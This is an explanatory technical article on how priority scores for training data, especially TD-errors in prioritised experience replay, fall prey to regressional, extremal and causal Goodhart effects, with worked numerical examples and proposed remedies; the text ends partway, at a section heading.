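# Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart effects in data-prioritisation signals

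## What is a priority score supposed to measure?

A priority score is a number that a machine-learning system computes for each item in its training data to determine whether, or how often, to train on that item. A program learning to play a video game may train most often on the moments it predicted worst, and a company training a language model may keep only the web pages that a classifier rates highly. The score is a proxy for something harder to observe, the item's learning value, which is how much the learner would improve by training on the item.

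Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, concerns stand-ins such as priority scores. A measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone uses the measure to make decisions. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this happens, three of which are relevant to priority scores. Selecting by an imperfect score also selects for its errors (the regressional effect). Strong selection reaches extreme scores, where the usual relation to the goal may no longer hold (the extremal effect). Acting on the score can change the relation itself (the causal effect). How these effects could arise with training data depends on what the scores are and how closely they can track learning value.

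### Unequal data and the replay buffer

A model's loss on an example measures how far its output is from the desired output. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each using a few examples. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each parameter increases, and moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Uniform sampling, the baseline for every priority score, gives each example the same chance of being used in the next step.

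Giving every example an equal chance of selection is wasteful if many examples are redundant. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) scored the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, by the size of the network's prediction error on each one after a few passes through the data. They discarded the lower-scoring half. Networks trained on the remaining half did slightly better on test images than networks trained on the full set.

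The imbalance can be much larger in reinforcement learning, where a program, the agent, learns from the rewards that follow its own actions. Each unit of its experience, called a transition, consists of a state, the action the agent took there, the reward it received and the state that came next. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with an artificial case. The agent walks along a chain of n states with one right action in each. A wrong action ends the attempt, and the only reward lies at the end of the chain. Random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 16 states, a record of every possible attempt holds 131,070 transitions, and only one carries a reward, so uniform sampling rarely selects it. When an oracle with hindsight picked, at each step, the transition that would reduce the overall error most, the agent learned exponentially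 faster. Real agents have no such oracle, as Schaul and colleagues acknowledge, and a priority score is an attempt at a practical substitute.

The agent draws from a record called its replay buffer. An agent without one uses each transition for a single update and then discards it. Because consecutive transitions are similar, its updates are strongly correlated, and it soon forgets rare events that would have been useful later. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), the DeepMind program that learned Atari games from screen images, kept its latest million transitions. For every four new transitions, it made one update using 32 stored ones drawn uniformly at random. It therefore used each transition eight times on average, whether or not the agent still had anything to learn from it.

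### The temporal-difference error

The score that Schaul and colleagues chose comes out of the update itself. Agents like DQN learn a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody can tell the agent the true total while it is learning, so it checks each estimate against a slightly better informed one: the reward it actually received, plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The difference is the temporal-difference error, or TD-error:

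δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose that in one transition the agent takes an action it values at 0.6, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state whose best action it values at 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the better informed estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. The TD-error is 1.45 − 0.6 = 0.85, which is positive because the outcome was better than expected. With a step size of 0.1, the agent raises its estimate from 0.6 to 0.685.

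In DQN, the estimate for the next state comes from a target network, an older copy of the agent's network that the training program periodically replaces. This is because training a network toward its own changing estimates can make it unstable. The formula is otherwise the same. The better informed estimate is still partly a guess, and δ depends on the network as well as the transition, so the TD-error of a stored transition changes as the network learns.

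Ranking transitions by the absolute error |δ| makes intuitive sense because a large error means surprise, and surprise suggests that there is something to learn. It also takes no extra computation, since the agent already computes δ for every update. Schaul and colleagues' ideal criterion was the expected learning progress from a transition, but they could not access this directly, so they used |δ| as a "reasonable proxy".

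### Learning value, and the part of it that an error can show

One can write down what the proxy is a proxy for. Let L be the loss on evaluation data, meaning the data or task that matters in the end, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on sample i. A training step of size η on this sample moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηgᵢ. The learning value of the sample is the resulting drop in evaluation loss:

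L(θ) − L(θ − ηgᵢ) ≈ η ∇L(θ) · gᵢ

The right-hand side is the step size times the dot product of the evaluation-loss gradient and the sample's gradient. (A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results.) To first order, it is positive if a gradient step on the sample also lowers the evaluation loss, zero if the step leaves that loss unchanged, and negative if the step raises it.

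Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived this formula for a different purpose, to trace which training examples had shaped a model's prediction on a given test example. They call examples with a positive contribution proponents and examples with a negative contribution opponents. The approximation ignores terms of the order of η², so it requires small steps. In this form it holds for plain gradient descent, and optimisers that rescale the gradient need an adjusted version. Within those limits it seems accurate. In the paper's test on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in test loss at each step, for 100 random test images, had a correlation of 0.978.

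The dot product also equals η · ‖∇L‖ · ‖gᵢ‖ · cos φ, where the double bars stand for the length of a gradient and φ is the angle between the two gradients. At any one moment, η and ‖∇L‖ are the same for every sample, so the product differs between samples only because of the length and direction of gᵢ.

Errors and losses carry information only about the length of a sample's gradient. For the TD-error, the update lowers ½δ² while holding the better informed estimate fixed, so the sample's gradient is −δ∇Q(s, a), and its length is |δ| times the length of ∇Q(s, a). The score |δ| is thus one of two factors in that length and does not include the angle. The sign of δ shows only whether the estimate for this state and action should go up or down, not how that change affects the evaluation loss, and the absolute value removes the sign anyway.

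Classification works in much the same way. Paul and colleagues show that the effect of one training example on the loss of any other, over a single step, is at most a constant times the length of the first example's gradient. Under some simplifying assumptions, that length is roughly proportional to the distance between the model's predicted class probabilities and the label, the error they used to prune CIFAR-10. They add in a footnote that examples with large scores may still contribute little because their gradients can cancel out.

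Ranking samples by gradient length can give a very different order from ranking them by learning value. Suppose a model has two parameters, the evaluation gradient is (1, 0) and the step size is 0.1 (these numbers are again invented). Sample A has gradient (0.5, 0), sample B has (0, 3) and sample C has (−2, 0). The order by length is B, C, A, but the learning values are +0.05 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. Only A, which has the smallest gradient, is worth training on. Training on C, which might be a photograph with the wrong label, does harm.

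In *Revisiting Prioritized Experience Replay*, Li, Lu and Miao (2021) reached a similar result for reinforcement learning with a different argument. They define the value of an experience as the change in a state's value caused by one update on that experience. In tabular Q-learning, which stores an entry for each state and action, an update changes one entry by the step size times the TD-error δ. A state's value is its largest entry, which cannot change by more than the updated entry does, so the value of an experience is at most the step size times |δ|. It is often much less. In simulations on a small maze, many experiences had sizeable TD-errors but a value of exactly zero, typically because they concerned actions that the agent would not take anyway.

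Li and colleagues also compared replay by TD-error size, |δ|, with replay by true value in a toy world of N cells in a row, where the agent can move in four directions and should always go east. Uniform replay needs 4N² replays on average to learn this, replay by largest |δ| needs 4N, and replay by true value needs N. For ten cells, that is 400, 40 and 10. Using |δ| captures most of the available gain here, but it needs four times as many replays as using true value because useless moves north or south can have the same |δ| as the useful move east.

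However, Li and colleagues measure value with the agent's own estimates, so an update that raises an estimate by mistake counts as valuable. For neural networks, where one update changes many estimates at once, the bound also holds only after they redefine value using the update's target estimate instead of the estimate it produces.

Even so, both results give only an upper bound on a sample's learning value. A small error is good evidence that the sample currently has little to offer, but a large error leaves open whether its value is large, zero or negative. The bound therefore justifies skipping low-scoring samples better than it justifies prioritising high-scoring ones. Whether high scores go with high learning value in practice depends on the data.

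Some scores include direction. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing the examples on which to fine-tune a language model, uses the dot product, with a validation example in place of the evaluation data. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, use directional information that takes less computation to obtain. They draw more transitions than they need and keep those on which the current network and its older copy agree about which way, and how far, the estimate should move. They report a median gain of 38 per cent in peak score on the Atari-10 benchmark, with less than 4 per cent more computing time. Their score picks out updates that the next copy of the target network is unlikely to reverse, but it gives no information about the evaluation loss.

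### Prioritised experience replay

Prioritised experience replay (PER), introduced by Schaul and colleagues, remains the standard example of a priority score in reinforcement learning. It replaces DQN's uniform sampling with the following procedure.

1. The agent stores each new transition with the highest priority in use so far, since it has no TD-error for it yet.
2. At each update it draws a minibatch in which transition i has probability P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α. The priority pᵢ is |δᵢ| + ε, and the small constant ε keeps transitions with zero error from dropping out for good.
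3. It gives each drawn transition an importance weight wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β, where N is the number of transitions in the buffer, and divides all weights by the largest one.
4. It recomputes the TD-error of each drawn transition and stores the new absolute value as that transition's priority. All other priorities stay as they were.
5. It updates the network and multiplies each transition's contribution by its weight.

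The exponent α sets the selection strength. At α = 0 the draw is uniform, and at α = 1 a transition with twice the priority is drawn twice as often. Suppose the buffer holds only three transitions, with absolute TD-errors of 0.85 (the one computed above), 0.2 and 0.05, and ignore ε. Their probabilities are 62, 26 and 11 per cent at α = 0.6, and 77, 18 and 5 per cent at α = 1.

The exponent β scales the updates without changing the sampling probabilities. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the weights in this small buffer are 0.51, 0.72 and 1, so the agent replays the most surprising transition most often but takes a smaller step each time. At β = 1, the weights are 0.18, 0.44 and 1, which fully offset the uneven sampling, at least in the average update. How partial correction affects what the agent learns is a separate question.

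The agent updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition. This avoids sweeping through a million transitions at every step, but it leaves most stored scores out of date. A transition with a small error on its first visit may not be replayed again for a very long time, or may leave the buffer before then.

For the Atari games, Schaul and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and increased β linearly from 0.4 to 1 during training. They also tried a variant that sets the priority to 1 divided by the transition's rank in the buffer, which makes it insensitive to outliers. For this variant they used α = 0.7 and increased β from 0.5 to 1. The rest followed the DQN set-up: a buffer of a million transitions, minibatches of 32, one update for every four new transitions, and rewards and TD-errors clipped to between −1 and 1. They cut the step size to a quarter of the baseline because replaying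 high-error transitions more often produces larger gradients.

The median score over 57 games rose from 111 with uniform replay to 128 with proportional priorities and 113 with rank-based priorities, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100. Learning was about twice as fast. Each game's score comes from a single training run, so small differences between variants mean little, but proportional priorities beat uniform replay on 42 of the 57 games.

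Prioritising by error also worked on labelled data in a preliminary test, where a large error pointed to examples that deserved more training. Schaul and colleagues removed 99 per cent of the examples of the digits 0 to 4 from a training set of handwritten digits and left the test set alone. Sampling by last-seen error came close to the accuracy of a training run in which they used their knowledge of the imbalance to weight the rare digits a hundredfold.

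PER became part of several strong game-playing agents, including Rainbow, Ape-X and R2D2, and its formulas have hardly changed since. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts them for training language models. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, still use α = 0.6 and a β that starts at 0.4. They describe the priority of a transition as "useful yet imperfect as a proxy for learning value". Schaul and colleagues had similarly warned that the TD-error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy.

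### How a proxy fails

In Manheim and Garrabrant's general model, a regulator wants states of the world with a high value of some goal G but can observe only a metric M. It sets a threshold c and permits the states in which M is at least c. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation causes the statistical relationship between M and G to collapse. In data prioritisation, the states are samples, M is the priority score, G is learning value and the threshold is the selection strength. A web-page filter has a literal threshold, whereas PER only makes high-scoring samples more likely to be selected. Manheim and Garrabrant count such probabilistic preference as selection pressure too.

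Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional effect as M = G + noise, where M is the priority score, G is the sample's learning value, and the noise is normally distributed. A sample with a very high score probably has both a high learning value and a large positive noise term. If G and the noise are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, a sample with a score of 2 has an expected learning value of 1. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. In this simple form it is also mild, because a higher score still means a higher expected learning value, although the expected value rises by less than the score.

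The extremal effect can be worse than the regressional one, and it has two forms. In model insufficiency, a simple metric fits ordinary cases because the terms it leaves out are small there. Selection then moves to cases where those terms are large, as when a straight line that fits the middle of a curve misses its ends. In a change of regime, the relation between the score M and the true value G changes above some score a, so that G = M + x up to a and G = M + y above it. A wind gauge, for example, may read systematically low above the speed it was designed for, which changes the link between measured wind and damage. If, for illustration, x = 0, y = −3 and a = 5, then a sample with a score of 5 is worth 5 but one with a score of 6 is worth 3, so stricter selection makes the outcome worse in absolute terms.

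In the causal effect the regulator does something to the system, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where it can do so.

- It may intervene on a shared cause of metric and goal. If a teacher drills general test-taking skills, students do better on two tests that used to correlate, but the remaining differences between students now have other sources, and one score predicts the other less well than before.
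- It may intervene on an intermediary through which the goal affects the metric. A fever, for instance, signals an infection by way of body temperature, and an ice bath improves the thermometer reading while the infection stays.
- It may manipulate the metric directly, like a teacher who changes the grades.

Their fourth variant, adversarial Goodhart, needs another agent with goals of its own that exploits the metric, and it is not at issue here.

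Manheim and Garrabrant put most weight on the distinction between selecting and intervening. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection. The regulator picks among existing states without changing them, and the problem is which ones it picks. The causal effect requires an action that changes the system, and it can occur even when the regulator understood the original relation perfectly. Filtering a fixed collection of web pages once is close to pure selection, since the filter doesn't change any page's score.

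Replay is different because every cycle involves both selection and intervention. Drawing transitions from the buffer is a selection. The update that follows is an intervention on the network, which is a shared cause of a transition's TD-error and its learning value because both depend on the current parameters. The agent then acts on its new estimates and fills the buffer with different transitions. PER's rule of giving new transitions the top priority, whatever their worth, is a harmless counterpart to direct manipulation of the metric. This mapping is an interpretation, since PER is older than the taxonomy and Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss replay.

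Technical work on priority scores also separates selection from intervention, under other names. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof state their exact results for a fixed buffer, fixed priorities and a fixed target network, so in effect they study selection without intervention. They warn that the priorities of different methods can drift apart during actual learning. The same problem arises in *LESS*, even though its score includes direction. After the first pass through the data, the model whose gradients define the score depends on the examples that the score selected, so *LESS* calls the selection problem "circular". To get around this, it first trains briefly on a random sample and computes the scores from that warm-up run.

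## Why do high TD-errors pick out noise?

A large TD-error can mean that the agent's estimate is wrong, or that the estimate is right and the agent was lucky or unlucky this time. Prioritised replay treats the two cases alike, because |δ| can be the same in both. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* describes transitions with a large error as having "high learning potential", which is true only when the estimate is wrong.

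### How much of a high score is noise

Manheim and Garrabrant's model, M = G + noise, makes it possible to calculate how much luck a selection contains. Let the learning value G have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise have mean 0 and variance σ², with both normal and independent of each other. A sample with score m can have learning value g only if its noise is m − g, so the probability density of g is proportional to

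exp(−g² / 2) · exp(−(m − g)² / 2σ²)

The factor in g² peaks at g = 0, because most samples have a middling learning value. The factor in m − g peaks at g = m, where the noise is zero. Their product is another normal curve. Setting the derivative of its exponent to zero gives g = (m − g) / σ², so the peak, which is also the mean, lies at

E[G | M = m] = m / (1 + σ²)

With σ = 1, a sample with a score of 3 has an expected learning value of 1.5 and expected noise of 1.5. With σ = 2, the expected learning value at the same score is 0.6. If a filter keeps the top 1 per cent of samples at σ = 1, their average score is about 3.8 and their average learning value about 1.9. Selecting on learning value itself, if it were observable, would raise that average learning value to 2.7.

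*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general version of this formula, for a reward model that scores a language model's answers. The shrinkage factor there is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)), where G is the goal. The paper interprets this to mean that optimisation acts on the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances.

In the general version, the effect also depends on how much the samples still differ in learning value. If the variance of G falls from 1 to 0.1 while the noise variance stays at 1, the factor drops from a half to an eleventh, and a sample with a score of 3 has an expected learning value of about 0.27. Training can reduce the variance of G in this way because it removes the errors that the agent can learn from and leaves the random ones.

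The formula assumes normal distributions, which real scores may not follow. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots reward scores for thousands of answers to each of four prompts and finds departures from the normal curve, particularly in the tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* that heavy-tailed noise can even make optimisation counterproductive.

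### The two parts of a squared TD-error

For the TD-error, the split into signal and noise follows from its definition. Call the better informed estimate the target, Y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), and let Ȳ be its average over everything that could follow action a in state s. The TD-error is then

δ = Y − Q(s, a) = (Ȳ − Q(s, a)) + (Y − Ȳ)

The term Ȳ − Q(s, a) is the mean error, the amount by which the estimate misses the average target. The term Y − Ȳ is the luck of this particular outcome. Squaring the sum and averaging over outcomes removes the cross term, because luck averages to zero, and leaves

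E[δ²] = (Ȳ − Q(s, a))² + Var(Y)

Training can remove the squared mean error, but the variance of the target would remain even if the estimate were exactly right. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives this split and calls the first part epistemic uncertainty (due to ignorance) and the second aleatoric uncertainty (due to chance).

Suppose an action ends the game with a reward of 0 or 2, decided by a fair coin. The target is just the reward, which has mean 1 and variance 1. If the agent's current estimate is 0.5, its TD-error is 1.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss. The squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. Of this, 0.25 is the square of the mean error and 1 is the variance of the reward. Once training has brought the estimate to 1, the agent has nothing left to learn, but its TD-error is still +1 or −1, so the average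 squared error has fallen by only a fifth, to 1.

This noise is worse than the noise in the normal model because it always raises the expected squared error, even though luck and mean error can cancel in a single outcome. Its size also varies with the state and action.

Noise also makes a sample less informative when there is something left to learn. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player must estimate the means of two distributions. The means are equal and the player is equally unsure of both, but one distribution has a larger variance. The player should take a new draw from the distribution with the smaller variance, because that draw gives more information about the mean.

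In an invented example, the player's uncertainty about each mean has variance 1, and the draws have variance 1 in one distribution and 4 in the other. A standard Bayesian update on one draw reduces the player's variance to 0.5 for the quieter distribution and 0.8 for the noisier one. But the expected squared surprise is 2 for the quieter distribution and 5 for the noisier one, so ranking by surprise would choose the draw from the noisier distribution, which is less informative.

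Whether learning can reduce a TD-error also depends on the agent. Schaul and colleagues name two causes of "unlearnable transitions" besides random rewards and random next states. The agent may see only part of the situation, so that identical screens lead to different outcomes. Or its network may lack the capacity to represent the true values, in which case even some of the mean error is permanent.

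### Why scoring a transition again does not help

The noise in a transition's TD-error persists across replays because the replay buffer stores the reward and next state that actually occurred, and every replay uses the same ones. Recomputing δ at each replay accounts for changes in the network, but the noise would average out only if each replay sampled a new outcome.

Suppose the buffer holds 100 transitions from the coin-flip action, half with a reward of 2 and half with a reward of 0, and the estimate is already 1. With a step size of 0.1, replaying a win moves the estimate to 1.1, and replaying a loss then moves it to 0.99. The estimate stays near the correct value, but every transition keeps a score close to 1. The signed errors would nearly cancel if averaged, but PER takes the absolute value of each one separately.

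The score does fall if the buffer holds only one transition from that state and action. Replaying a single win repeatedly pulls the estimate towards 2 and shrinks the TD-error towards zero. But the low score is then as misleading as the high one was, because the agent has fitted its estimate to a lucky outcome and is wrong by 1.

### How the noise takes over as learning succeeds

A larger example, again with invented numbers, shows how much replay the noise can absorb. A buffer holds 10,000 transitions:

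- 100 have a coin-flip reward whose mean the agent has already learned, so |δ| = 1 and there is nothing left to learn.
- 500 have an error of 0.5 that the agent can learn to remove.
- 9,400 have a small learnable error of 0.05, because the agent has nearly mastered them.

Under PER with α = 1, each transition's share of replay is its absolute error divided by the sum of all absolute errors. That sum is 100 × 1 + 500 × 0.5 + 9,400 × 0.05 = 820, so the noisy 1 per cent of the buffer gets about 12 per cent of the replay. Once training has reduced every learnable error to 0.005, the sum is 149.5. The noisy transitions still account for 100 of that, so their share rises to about 67 per cent, and about 21 of the 32 draws in a minibatch go to transitions the agent can't learn from.

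Schaul and colleagues chose an exponent of α = 0.6 for Atari, which compresses the differences between priorities and reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The table shows each group's percentage of replay.

| Group | Uniform | α = 1, early | α = 1, late | α = 0.6, early | α = 0.6, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy (100) | 1 | 12 | 67 | 5 | 20 |
| Learnable (500) | 5 | 30 | 2 | 17 | 4 |
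| Nearly learned (9,400) | 94 | 57 | 31 | 78 | 76 |

The noisy transitions did not change between the early and late stages. Their share of draws grew because the TD-errors on the other transitions shrank, so under this rule the effect gets stronger as the agent improves. Even with full importance-weight correction, an agent using α = 1 would still have used two-thirds of its late draws on the noisy transitions.

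The rank-based variant of PER uses only the order of the errors, not their size, so the noisy transitions keep the same share of samples for as long as they occupy the top 100 ranks. With the published α = 0.7, that share is about 21 per cent at both stages. Using ranks therefore prevents the share from growing, but in this example the share is larger early on than it is under proportional priorities with α = 0.6.

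### Noise spikes and the noisy television

When Schaul and colleagues introduced prioritised experience replay, they began with greedy prioritisation, which always replays the transition with the largest stored error. They found it sensitive to noise spikes, for example when rewards are random. In the buffer of 10,000 transitions, a greedy agent would replay the 100 coin flips and never reach the 500 transitions it could learn from.

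Bootstrapping, which uses the agent's own estimate of the next state's value in the target, can make the noise worse. Errors in that estimate also enter the TD-error, so even a game without randomness can produce noisy scores. Greedy replay also concentrates on a small part of the experience, which makes the agent prone to overfitting. PER samples probabilistically to address these problems.

"Prioritized Experience Replay" describes its test environments as near-deterministic, so most large TD-errors there probably did reflect something the agent had yet to learn. Its good results on Atari are therefore weak evidence of how well its method handles random rewards.

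Carrasco-Davis and colleagues compare the problem to the noisy TV, a thought experiment from research on exploration. Some agents earn a bonus for reaching situations they cannot predict, which encourages them to visit new places. If such an agent finds a television that changes channel at random, it stays in front of the screen, because the picture never becomes predictable and the bonus never runs out. PER can likewise keep replaying noisy experiences. This wastes draws from experience the agent already has, whereas the exploring agent also fills its future experience with noise.

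Carrasco-Davis and colleagues built two small tasks to demonstrate the effect. In one, an agent estimated the average reward of five slot-machine arms. All five had the same average reward, but each arm was noisier than the one before. When the agent prioritised by TD-error, it sampled the noisiest arm too often and the steadiest too rarely. Its estimates were less accurate than when it prioritised by the actual distance between each estimate and the true average, which a real agent could not know.

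The buffer in this task held one transition per arm and redrew its reward after every replay. The agent could therefore learn something new by replaying even the noisiest arm. An ordinary buffer does not redraw rewards, so replaying a noisy transition there is even less useful.

The other task was a maze with very noisy rewards near the start and one much larger, fixed reward at the end. PER concentrated its replay on the noisy squares, yet learned faster than uniform replay, so a score that picks out noise can still be better than no score.

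### Is this a Goodhart effect at all?

The maze result fits an argument in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online post about Garrabrant's classification, that the regressional effect is not an instance of Goodhart's law. If a higher score always means a higher expected value, the measure still tracks the goal. It was imperfect before anyone selected on it and is no worse at the highest scores. On this view, the regressional effect is only the obvious fact that nobody can perfectly optimise what they cannot perfectly measure.

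The post proposes either dropping the category or widening the definition of Goodhart's law to include it. Its author prefers a definition that counts only failures beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation. Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant draws the connection more clearly to "tails come apart", the observation that even when two quantities are strongly correlated, the highest cases of one are usually not the highest of the other.

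Garrabrant introduced the classification in his 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, where he calls the regressional effect "by far the most benign" of the four. Someone facing only this effect should still choose the option with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* draws a similar conclusion from its formula, in which the true reward must keep rising with the proxy if no other effect is present.

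In the normal model with σ = 1, the correlation between score and learning value is 0.71 across all samples but about 0.30 within the top 1 per cent by score. According to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, correlations usually fall when the range of a variable is restricted, but Garrabrant probably did not have this in mind. Expected learning value still rises with score at the same rate within the top 1 per cent, so the lower correlation alone does not make selection harmful.

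The objection therefore holds against the normal model. It is weaker against TD-errors because it depends on every sample being equally noisy, which may easily not be true in a replay buffer. In the buffer of 10,000, learnable error rises with the score at first but then drops to zero. Transitions that score 0.05 or 0.5 have that much error to learn, while those that score 1 have none.

The average learnable error per draw shows how prioritising affects learning. In the early stage it is 0.072 under uniform sampling and 0.18 under PER with α = 1, so prioritising makes each draw two and a half times as useful by this measure. In the late stage it is 0.005 under uniform sampling and 0.0017 under the same PER rule, which makes each draw only about a third as useful. With α = 0.6, the late-stage loss relative to uniform sampling is only about a fifth.

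The late stage is deliberately extreme, since all the learnable errors are equal and PER has no useful differences to exploit. In a real buffer, some transitions would still be more useful to learn from than others, and new ones would keep arriving. Even so, the example shows that selection can help on average at one stage of training but not at a later one. Someone who reserves "regressional" for cases where the noise is equal across transitions might classify the late stage as an extremal effect, because the highest scores no longer mean what moderate ones do. Under either label, the cause is that the score includes a variance that training cannot reduce.

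### Why shrinkage is not an easy cure

Another reply is that statisticians solved this problem long ago, so one could apply their correction to every priority. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the regressional effect as predictable disappointment. An estimate that is unbiased across all options is too high, on average, for the option that looks best. A Bayesian estimate removes this disappointment by moving each score towards the typical value, as m / (1 + σ²) does.

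If all samples are equally noisy, however, shrinkage gives a more accurate estimate of what the selected samples are worth but doesn't change which samples the agent replays. The formula divides every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. PER's probabilities don't change either, because they depend only on the ratios between priorities.

Shrinkage can improve the selection when the noise differs between samples and its size is known. Suppose sample A has a score of 3 and a noise variance of 5, while sample B has a score of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. After shrinkage, their expected values are 0.5 and 0.8, so B should come first although its raw score is a third of A's.

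*Embedded Agency* gives a more dramatic example. The true value y is normal with variance 1, and the observed score is y + 10 or y − 10 with equal probability. A score of 9.5 almost certainly comes from a true value of −0.5, and a score of −8.5 from a true value of 1.5. Ranking by raw score puts the worse option first, but a Bayesian can remove almost all the noise just by knowing that it is ±10.

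Demski and Garrabrant name two obstacles to using this cure in general. Bayesian estimates often require too much computation, and they can be trusted only if the truth is among the model's hypotheses. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski retracted his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes the regressional effect. A Bayesian whose starting assumptions are wrong can keep making estimates that are systematically too high, even after seeing many outcomes.

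Demski argues that estimates need to be calibrated, meaning that nobody could improve them by moving all those of a given size up or down. A learner can become calibrated by comparing many past estimates with what happened. The *AISC team report*, a later post that takes up Demski's argument, adds that optimisation usually leads away from the cases for which designers have much data about true values. Correcting the estimates then depends heavily on prior assumptions, which are hard to specify.

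If a replay buffer stores a reward of 2 for an action whose estimated value is 1, the TD-error is 1. That error is entirely learnable if the action always gives a reward of 2, but entirely noise if the action gives 0 or 2 on a coin toss. The stored transition is identical in both cases, so replaying it can't distinguish them, no matter how many times it is repeated. In the original post, Garrabrant suggests estimating the true value more accurately with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. For a TD-error, that could be another visit to the same state and action, or a separate estimate of how widely the outcomes vary.

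## Can the noise be taken out of the score, and does that help?

A stored transition does not show whether its TD-error comes from ignorance or luck, so a correction needs other information. Researchers have tried using the errors on other visits to the same state, an older copy of the network, the disagreement among several estimates, and the errors later in the same episode. Each method replaces |δ| in PER's sampling rule with a new priority. The method that uses later errors in the episode is meant to discount transitions whose target relies on a bad estimate of the next state's value, not to correct for random outcomes. Such bad estimates can occur even in a game without chance.

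### Averaging the error over visits

The most direct remedy is to rank transitions by their mean TD-error, because luck averages to zero over many outcomes and ignorance does not. Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, call this expected PER. Alongside its value estimates, the agent trains a second estimator, h(s), to predict the TD-error from the state. Each time it computes a TD-error δ in state s, it moves the prediction a small step towards δ:

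w ← w + a · (δ − h(s)) · ∇h(s)

Here w denotes the estimator's parameters and a its step size. The priority is the size of h(s). In the earlier coin-flip example, the reward is 0 or 2 and the agent already correctly values the action at 1. The TD-errors are therefore +1 and −1, so h(s) settles near 0, and so does the priority.

A DQN agent would have to train the estimate h(s) just for this purpose, but an agent that uses EQRC already has it, because that learning algorithm relies on h(s) to keep its updates stable.

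Because h depends on the state alone, it averages over the agent's actions as well as over chance. Suppose the agent overrates one action by 1, underrates another by 1, and takes both equally often. Then h(s) is 0, and expected PER gives low priority to a state where the agent has much to learn. This cannot happen when the agent only estimates how good each state is under a fixed policy, but it could when the agent must choose between actions.

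### Comparing the network with its older copy

Reducible-loss replay, or ReLo, dates from 2023. Sujit, Nath and colleagues, in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss*, adapted it from a method for labelled data that compares a model's loss with the loss of a second model trained on held-out examples. A reinforcement learner has no natural held-out set, so they use the target network, the older copy of the agent's network that DQN keeps anyway:

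ReLo = (Y − Q(s, a))² − (Y − Q̄(s, a))²

Y is the target, Q the current estimate and Q̄ the older copy's estimate. Negative values count as zero, and a small constant ensures that every transition can still be sampled. The method needs one extra pass through the target network for each minibatch, but no extra training or new settings. Sujit and colleagues noticed almost no change in computing time.

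ReLo is another attempt to remove random outcomes from the score. If the current network and its older copy both value the coin flip at 1, both losses are 1 and the score is zero, whichever way the coin fell. However, a transition with a learnable error of 0.5 also scores zero if the two copies agree on it. The score is positive only when the older copy fits the target better than the current network does, so by this formula ReLo picks out what the network has recently got worse at, which is closer to measuring forgetting than to measuring what remains to be learned.

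One experiment fits this reading well. For 100,000 steps, Sujit and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal in one room of a small grid. They then started the agents only in a second room, which had its own goal. After a million steps, the ReLo agents still succeeded on the first task 63 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent with uniform replay and 29 per cent with PER. They also did best on the second task, succeeding 74 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent with uniform replay and 26 per cent with PER.

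Noise gets back into the score when the two copies of the network differ. Suppose the current network values the coin flip at 1.1, the older copy values it at 1, and the stored reward is 0. ReLo is then 1.21 − 1 = 0.21. For a transition with a certain reward of 1 and the same two estimates, ReLo is only 0.01. The unlucky coin flip therefore gets 21 times the priority from the same small drift in the network.

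Even so, ReLo handled noise much better than PER in the published tests. In a grid with one square of random reward near the centre, PER replayed that square heavily and had not learned to reach the goal by the time its experience ran out. Uniform replay and ReLo both did better. Sujit and colleagues also added random noise to the rewards of four simulated robot tasks. In one, where a four-legged robot has to run, the average TD-error on fresh data after training was 0.19 with ReLo, 0.50 with uniform replay and 5.22 with PER.

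Without added noise, ReLo scored higher than both uniform replay and PER on six of nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks. It beat uniform replay on two of three robot tasks from OpenAI Gym and on three of five simplified Atari games. It also beat Rainbow, an agent that uses PER, on 15 of 24 full Atari games, but that test ran for only 2 million frames per game, a hundredth of the usual amount, and did not include uniform replay.

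### Dividing by the spread of outcomes

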